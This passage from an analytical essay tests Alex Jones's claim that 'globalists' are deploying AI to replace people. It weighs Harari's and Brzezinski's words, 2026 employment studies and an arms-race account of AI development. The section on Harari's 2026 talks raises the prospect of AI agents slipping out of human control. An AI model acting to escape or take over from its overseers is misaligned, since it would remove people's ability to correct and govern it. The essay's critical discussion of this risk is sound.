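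On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Harari argued against theories about a "global cabal". He said the world is too complicated for a small group to control. His example was the United States, which had enormous military power and the best-funded intelligence services when it invaded Iraq in 2003, but ended up strengthening Iran. He also said such a group could not stay hidden. The Iraq example is a strong argument against any theory in which plotters arrange wars and pandemics and everything goes as they intended. The secrecy argument is weaker against Jones, who says that the globalists publish their plans and that he is only reading them out.

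### Rejecting Harari without a plot

Some of what Harari says is contentious even in full context. At Davos he told people to get used to the idea that they are "no longer mysterious souls" and are now "hackable animals". He stated this as fact, saying "That's what we are." Many religious people will think it false, whether or not they believe any theory about the WEF. The argument also has a gap, because even if a computer could predict everything a person did, that would not settle whether people have souls.

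Darshana Narayanan, an evolutionary biologist who trained at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, has also objected. In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), she argues that the bracelet would not work because an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster, and no bodily measurement can show which one did without knowledge of the situation. She adds that taking more bodily measurements or watching the face does not solve the problem, because people differ in how they feel and express emotions.

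If Narayanan is right, Harari's formula overstates what data can do, since more data about the body would not necessarily give anyone access to the mind. Her objection is less reassuring about his fears for North Korea, because a dictator might still send people to the camps based on a bracelet that could not distinguish anger from the effects of caffeine. Narayanan herself writes that if people come to believe machines know them better than they know themselves, employers and police will trust a bad algorithm to decide who is employable or who is a security risk.

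The most serious political charge against Harari comes from the left. The reviewer of Jones's book in Current Affairs thought Jones was wrong to see Harari as a promoter of a new world order, but called Harari "an overpraised thinker" whose work helps to rationalise Silicon Valley's "most anti-democratic ideas". Narayanan explains how that might happen. In *Homo Deus*, Harari describes "Dataism", the belief that organisms are just data-processing systems and that better systems will eventually take over their decisions. He presents it as other people's creed, but then says it has "already conquered most of the scientific establishment". Narayanan found that the footnote for this claim cites four books, three of them by non-scientists.

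She objects that this makes the rise of the algorithms seem inevitable. She prefers the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", in which particular companies invented a way to make money by watching people and influencing what they do. On this account, governments can regulate the practice because companies invented it.

The charge is about half right. Harari names corporations among the dangers, and he called for regulation of data at Davos itself, which counts against the idea that he serves Silicon Valley. But when he says that some companies will soon be able to "systematically hack all the people", he accepts their most boastful claims about their products. That is a strong endorsement for firms that sell targeted advertising or software for screening job applicants.

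### Harari on AI in 2026

Harari returned to Davos in 2026 for a session the WEF published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He gave a fuller statement on 5 October at the Union Chapel in London, in conversation with the journalist and Nobel peace prize winner Maria Ressa. The Nerve published an edited extract as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

By October 2026, Harari's main fear had changed. In 2020 he had told Davos that he was not talking about robots rebelling against humans, and that much more primitive AI was enough to upset the world. The danger he described in that speech was a human, the new Stalin, using AI. In 2026 he was saying that AIs are "agents, not tools", because they can make decisions by themselves, whereas a person always decides whether to use nuclear energy to light a city or destroy one. "Chickens don't control humans," he said,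 and he knew of no case in history or evolution of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one.

Harari told Ressa that "right now, we are still in control," but that a few wrong decisions could change that very quickly and nobody knew how much time was left. Asked whether AI development should stop or pause, he said no, because existing systems could do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. But he wanted companies to give up the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which he called unsafe and "ideological, almost religious".

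He also came close to taking back what he had said about souls. He said AI would take over "everything made of words", including any religion that rests entirely on a text, and that people who wanted to stay free would have to ask what they were "beyond the words".

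## From predictions about AI to a plan to replace people

On his show on 1 June 2026, Jones said of AI that "the globalists are deploying it to replace us". A few weeks earlier he had called it a technology "being deployed to make us obsolete", according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*. Put together from the 2022 book and the broadcasts, his argument runs roughly like this:

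1. AI will make a great many people economically unnecessary.
2. Influential people say that it will.
3. Those people speak for one coordinated group, the globalists.
4. The group wants this to happen.
5. The group is able to bring it about.

Jones concludes that AI is part of a plan to replace people. The second premise is true. Harari has said it often, and sakusha records that Jones's book quotes him predicting that the system will value only "a new elite of upgraded superhumans rather than the mass of the population". The other four premises need closer examination.

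The word "replace" also changes meaning. A company replaces a worker by giving the job to a machine, but Jones's conclusion is about replacing human beings themselves. His sequel, *The Great Awakening* (2023), apparently goes further and warns of a "digital god" that will decide which people are no longer necessary. That phrase comes from Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of The Great Awakening*, which is clumsily written and a weak guide to Jones's text.

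### Is AI making people unnecessary?

Jones complained in the June broadcast that there would be no studies of what AI does to people, but economists have been studying its effect on jobs closely. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. They found no evidence of job losses across the whole economy, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it can do much of the work. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in those occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The paper's headline figure is the resulting 19% shortfall in the most exposed occupations relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier.

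Employers seem to have created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers have seen nothing comparable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists' summary, is cautious about the cause. It reports that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data do. But the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms.

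A March 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic found even less. The difference in unemployment between exposed and sheltered workers was small and insignificant, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. The blog also reports a 14% drop in the rate at which young people found jobs in exposed occupations, which the researchers considered only marginally significant. Anthropic sells the technology, so it has an interest in the answer, but its finding is not far from the Stanford one. Economists also disagree about how much AI adds to output. Fortune (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, gets far lower estimates than Brynjolfsson. If Acemoglu is right, employers have less reason to replace workers.

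As of 2026, the people falling behind are mostly at the start of their careers, unlike the fifty-year-old truck driver in Harari's example. One possible reason is that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, and less good at what workers learn from years on the job.

None of this refutes the first premise, which is about the future. AI is improving fast, and payroll records from 2026 are a poor guide to 2036. Jones can reasonably worry about the outcome, but he is wrong to treat it as settled, and a young graduate who struggles to find a first job is still far from unnecessary.

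### Brzezinski's "controlled and directed society"

Even a correct forecast does not by itself show what the forecaster wants. The most useful passage Jones cites on this point is by Zbigniew Brzezinski, a political scientist at Columbia University who later became President Carter's national security adviser. It describes how "a more controlled and directed society" would gradually arrive, under an elite that uses modern techniques to influence behaviour and keep everyone under surveillance. sakusha, who found Schwab's writing vague, thought this passage was "clearly negative for the majority of us".

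The passage is negative, as Brzezinski intended. It comes from a section of *Between Two Ages* (1970) headed "The End of Liberal Democracy?", and the sentence just before it reads, "Another threat, less overt but no less basic, confronts liberal democracy." In the next sentence, the "it" in "it involves" refers to this threat. sakusha's extract from page 63 of Jones's book omits the first sentence, which leaves "it" with nothing to refer to. The omission doesn't prove that Jones cut the warning, because sakusha may have started copying after it.

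In *Between Two Ages*, Brzezinski also wrote that the elite's claim to power would rest on "allegedly superior scientific know-how", and the word "allegedly" suggests that he was not an admirer. On the same page, he described how the change might happen, through a lasting social crisis, a charismatic leader and the use of mass media to win public trust. He thought the left might accept such controls in the name of progress and conservatives in the name of order. He called the outcome "profoundly pessimistic", and in a footnote he wrote that America would lose its "humane and individualistic qualities".

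A worse version of the quotation also circulates. *Sneak-Preview*, a post on the Antiwar.com blog, begins the passage with "The technotronic era involves the gradual appearance of a more controlled society." This wording removes the reference to a threat and changes the subject of the sentence, so a danger that Brzezinski wanted readers to notice becomes a feature of the age. Jones is not to blame for this change, because the extract by sakusha has the original wording.

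Jones could reply that Brzezinski helped to found the Trilateral Commission in 1973 and later held high office, so he may have helped to cause what he had warned of. But the evidence for that would have to come from what Brzezinski did in government, not from the 1970 passage. His warning is no more evidence that he wanted what he described than Jones's own warnings about AI surveillance are evidence that Jones wants it.

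Jones connects Brzezinski to the plot through technocracy, or rule by people who claim authority from technical or scientific expertise. He calls it "a monopoly on power, held jointly by Big Business and Big Government", with China as the "poster child". In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Great Reset Quotes*, Jones writes that technocracy developed at Columbia in the early 1930s, so Brzezinski, who worked there decades later, "was aware of" it. He no doubt was, but that is a thin connection. Jones also passes on an interviewee's claim that *Brave New World* was a direct attack on technocracy, and dates both the novel and the movement's arrival at Columbia to 1933. Huxley published the novel in 1932, so by Jones's dating he would have been attacking the movement before it was established at Columbia.

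### Who are the globalists?

The third premise is that Schwab, Harari, Brzezinski and the rest belong to one group. During Barack Obama's presidency, Jones put its size at "a few thousand people" who were "in on the whole deal", according to The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan*. He describes the group's history in the 2022 book. According to sakusha's summary, the Trilateral Commission began as a small and secretive body, handed its role to the United Nations in 1974, and later became the WEF, which was more open about its plans.

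Jones's account does not fit the dates. Schwab founded the WEF in 1971, two years before the Trilateral Commission existed, and the commission is still a separate organisation. The 1974 United Nations resolution that Jones cites, on a "New International Economic Order", does not fit his account either. Developing countries campaigned for it, and the rich countries from which the commission drew its members had strong reservations.

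Jones has a stronger case when he says that members of the commission could expect senior government jobs whichever party won. Brzezinski is an example. Voters have good reason to dislike networks like this, which give some people far more influence than others. But people who attend the same meetings can want different things, and a list of members does not show what they agreed to do.

Much of the apparent agreement comes from the word "globalist". At Davos in 2020 Harari said that "good nationalists must be also globalists", which sounds like a confession to anyone who uses the word as Jones does. Harari then explained that by globalism he meant "a commitment to some global rules", not a global government, the end of national traditions or unlimited immigration. His example was the football World Cup, in which France and Croatia compete fiercely but have to accept the same rules to play.

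The comparison with football makes regulating AI look a little too easy. A football federation can throw out a team that cheats, but enforcing rules on dangerous AI would probably require inspectors with access to companies and military laboratories, and a body with that much power could abuse it. Jones could fairly raise that risk. Yet in June 2026 he complained that "we're not going to have any controls" on AI, and Harari was asking for such controls.

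Jones uses "globalist" much more loosely. Media Matters' *Alex Jones attacks “globalists” after Trump shooting* (2024) records that two days after a gunman shot Trump in July 2024, Jones threatened "globalists, senators or people" and, in the same rant, "Silicon Valley people". If a globalist is anyone who builds AI, then it is true by definition that globalists are building AI, but this implies nothing about Davos or a plan.

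"Globalist" is also used as a code word for Jews. Current Affairs did not find the book explicitly antisemitic, but pointed out that Jones had promoted antisemitic conspiracy theories before. Its review also mentioned an Amazon customer who loved the book and was disappointed only that Jones had written "globalists" throughout instead of "Jews". Jones's villains include both Jews (Kissinger, Soros and Harari) and non-Jews (David Rockefeller and Brzezinski). But for centuries people have told a similar story about Jews, in which a small international clique controls money and governments and spreads disease, and a reader who already believes it can easily read "globalists" as "Jews". This is a serious reason to object to the book, though it does not show that Jones intended that reading, and the case against his theory does not depend on it.

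### Who builds AI, and who wants it?

The World Economic Forum's public role in AI is mostly to provide a platform, as it did for Harari in 2026, while the money comes from elsewhere. Investment in computing infrastructure for AI reached roughly 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, twice the share a year earlier, according to a September report in Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who are among the executives driving the boom in data centres (Spotlight PA, 2026), do not need permission from Schwab or his successors.

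Jones's best link between the WEF and the technology industry is probably Larry Fink. Fink is one of the WEF's interim co-chairs, and his company, BlackRock, holds shares in most of the large American technology firms on behalf of its clients. But his influence comes from BlackRock, and he would keep it if the WEF closed.

The most powerful promoter of the AI build-out is Donald Trump, who endorsed Jones's book. In January 2025 he stood beside Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank to announce Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in AI infrastructure (Nover, *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*). In 2026 Trump told communities resisting data centres to "let Data Reign". Trump and Musk are both awkward for Jones's theory. If the globalists are the people deploying AI, they include a president who campaigns against globalism and a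 man who Jones said in 2023 was joining "our team".

These people also don't behave like a group with one plan. Media Matters describes how the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and how the administration then put export controls on two of the company's models in June 2026 after tense calls with its chief executive. Trump's own advisers were divided over how far to regulate AI. Some do coordinate openly, but in a more ordinary way. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to a pro-AI political fund, had $50 million to spend on defending data centres in states such as Kansas and Ohio, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). This lobbying may well succeed, but its aim is to get buildings approved.

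Many companies would certainly like to spend less on wages, but that does not mean they want fewer people in the world, because people are also their customers. Jones quotes Senator Barry Goldwater's complaint that the Trilateral Commission saw the population as "nothing more than producing and consuming units". If the commission did see people that way, it had a strong reason to want them to keep working and buying.

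Jones made a similar complaint on 3 December 2026, when he posted clips of an argument with "Nora", an AI avatar made by the Seattle company Nuance Labs. *Alex Jones Argues With AI, Which Promptly Hangs Up on Him* (Luciano, 2026) reports that Jones compared the avatar to the light on an anglerfish and accused "an aggressive AI company" of feeding on lonely men. He may be right that some companies will profit from loneliness, but such a company needs the lonely men, and its motive would be money.

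### The plot came before the AI

Jones was alleging a plan to get rid of most people long before Schwab and Harari made the statements he cites as evidence. His film *Endgame: Blueprint for Global Enslavement* came out on 1 November 2007. It claims that a network obsessed with eugenics has been steering the world for hundreds of years and intends to eliminate most of humanity and enslave the rest. Schwab popularised the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" only in 2015, the year Harari talked to Kahneman about superfluous people.

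It is reasonable to start with a theory and find evidence later, provided the evidence could have counted against it. Jones keeps alleging the same plot but changes the method: eugenics in 2007, the deliberate release of COVID-19 followed by vaccines that would "kill or maim a large part of the population" in the 2022 book, and AI by 2026.

The book's evidence for the COVID-19 claim includes a scientific article about making bat coronaviruses able to infect humans and Event 201, a pandemic exercise that Johns Hopkins University, the WEF and the Gates Foundation held in October 2019. The article is relevant to whether a laboratory could have made such a virus, and the exercise shows that people expected a pandemic sooner or later. Neither is evidence that anybody released one. Whether the virus escaped from a laboratory is still disputed, but an escape would have been an accident. According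 to Shortform's summary of *The Great Awakening*, Jones blames scientists and their backers for failing to think through the risks of such research, a charge of carelessness that fits badly with deliberate release. The vaccine prediction has failed. Billions of people took the vaccines, and no large part of the population died or was maimed.

### An arms race without a planner

In the Davos speech that his critics cite as evidence of the plot, Harari gave a different explanation of how AI could do great harm. He said almost every country will insist that it doesn't want to build killer robots but can't trust its rivals to hold back, "so we must do it first". If such an arms race develops in AI and bioengineering, he said, it does not matter who wins, because "the loser will be humanity".

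Governments and companies can bring about an outcome that none of them wants. Suppose two governments would each prefer that neither builds a dangerous system, but each thinks the worst result is to hold back while the other goes ahead. If neither can check what the other is doing, both may build one. Similarly, an employer that would rather keep its staff may still automate if a cheaper competitor would otherwise drive it out of business.

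Much of what people said about AI in 2026 fits this account. Trump at first delayed an order asking companies to show the government new models before release, because he feared it would make the United States less competitive. The broadcaster Glenn Beck, who helped spread the Great Reset conspiracy theory in 2020, signed an open letter calling for limits on AI. He also defended data centres, asking listeners how they would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". Fear of a rival can explain why Beck wants restraint but still supports building, without anyone having recruited him into a plot.

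Executives and ministers are still responsible for choosing to take part in the race, and some of them exaggerate the threat from China to avoid regulation. If Jones replied that somebody started the race on purpose, he would have to say who did it and how they got Washington and Beijing to cooperate. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If there is a planner, the public needs to expose and remove the people responsible. That would not be enough in a race, because their replacements would face the same pressures, so governments would need an agreement that let each side verify the other's compliance.
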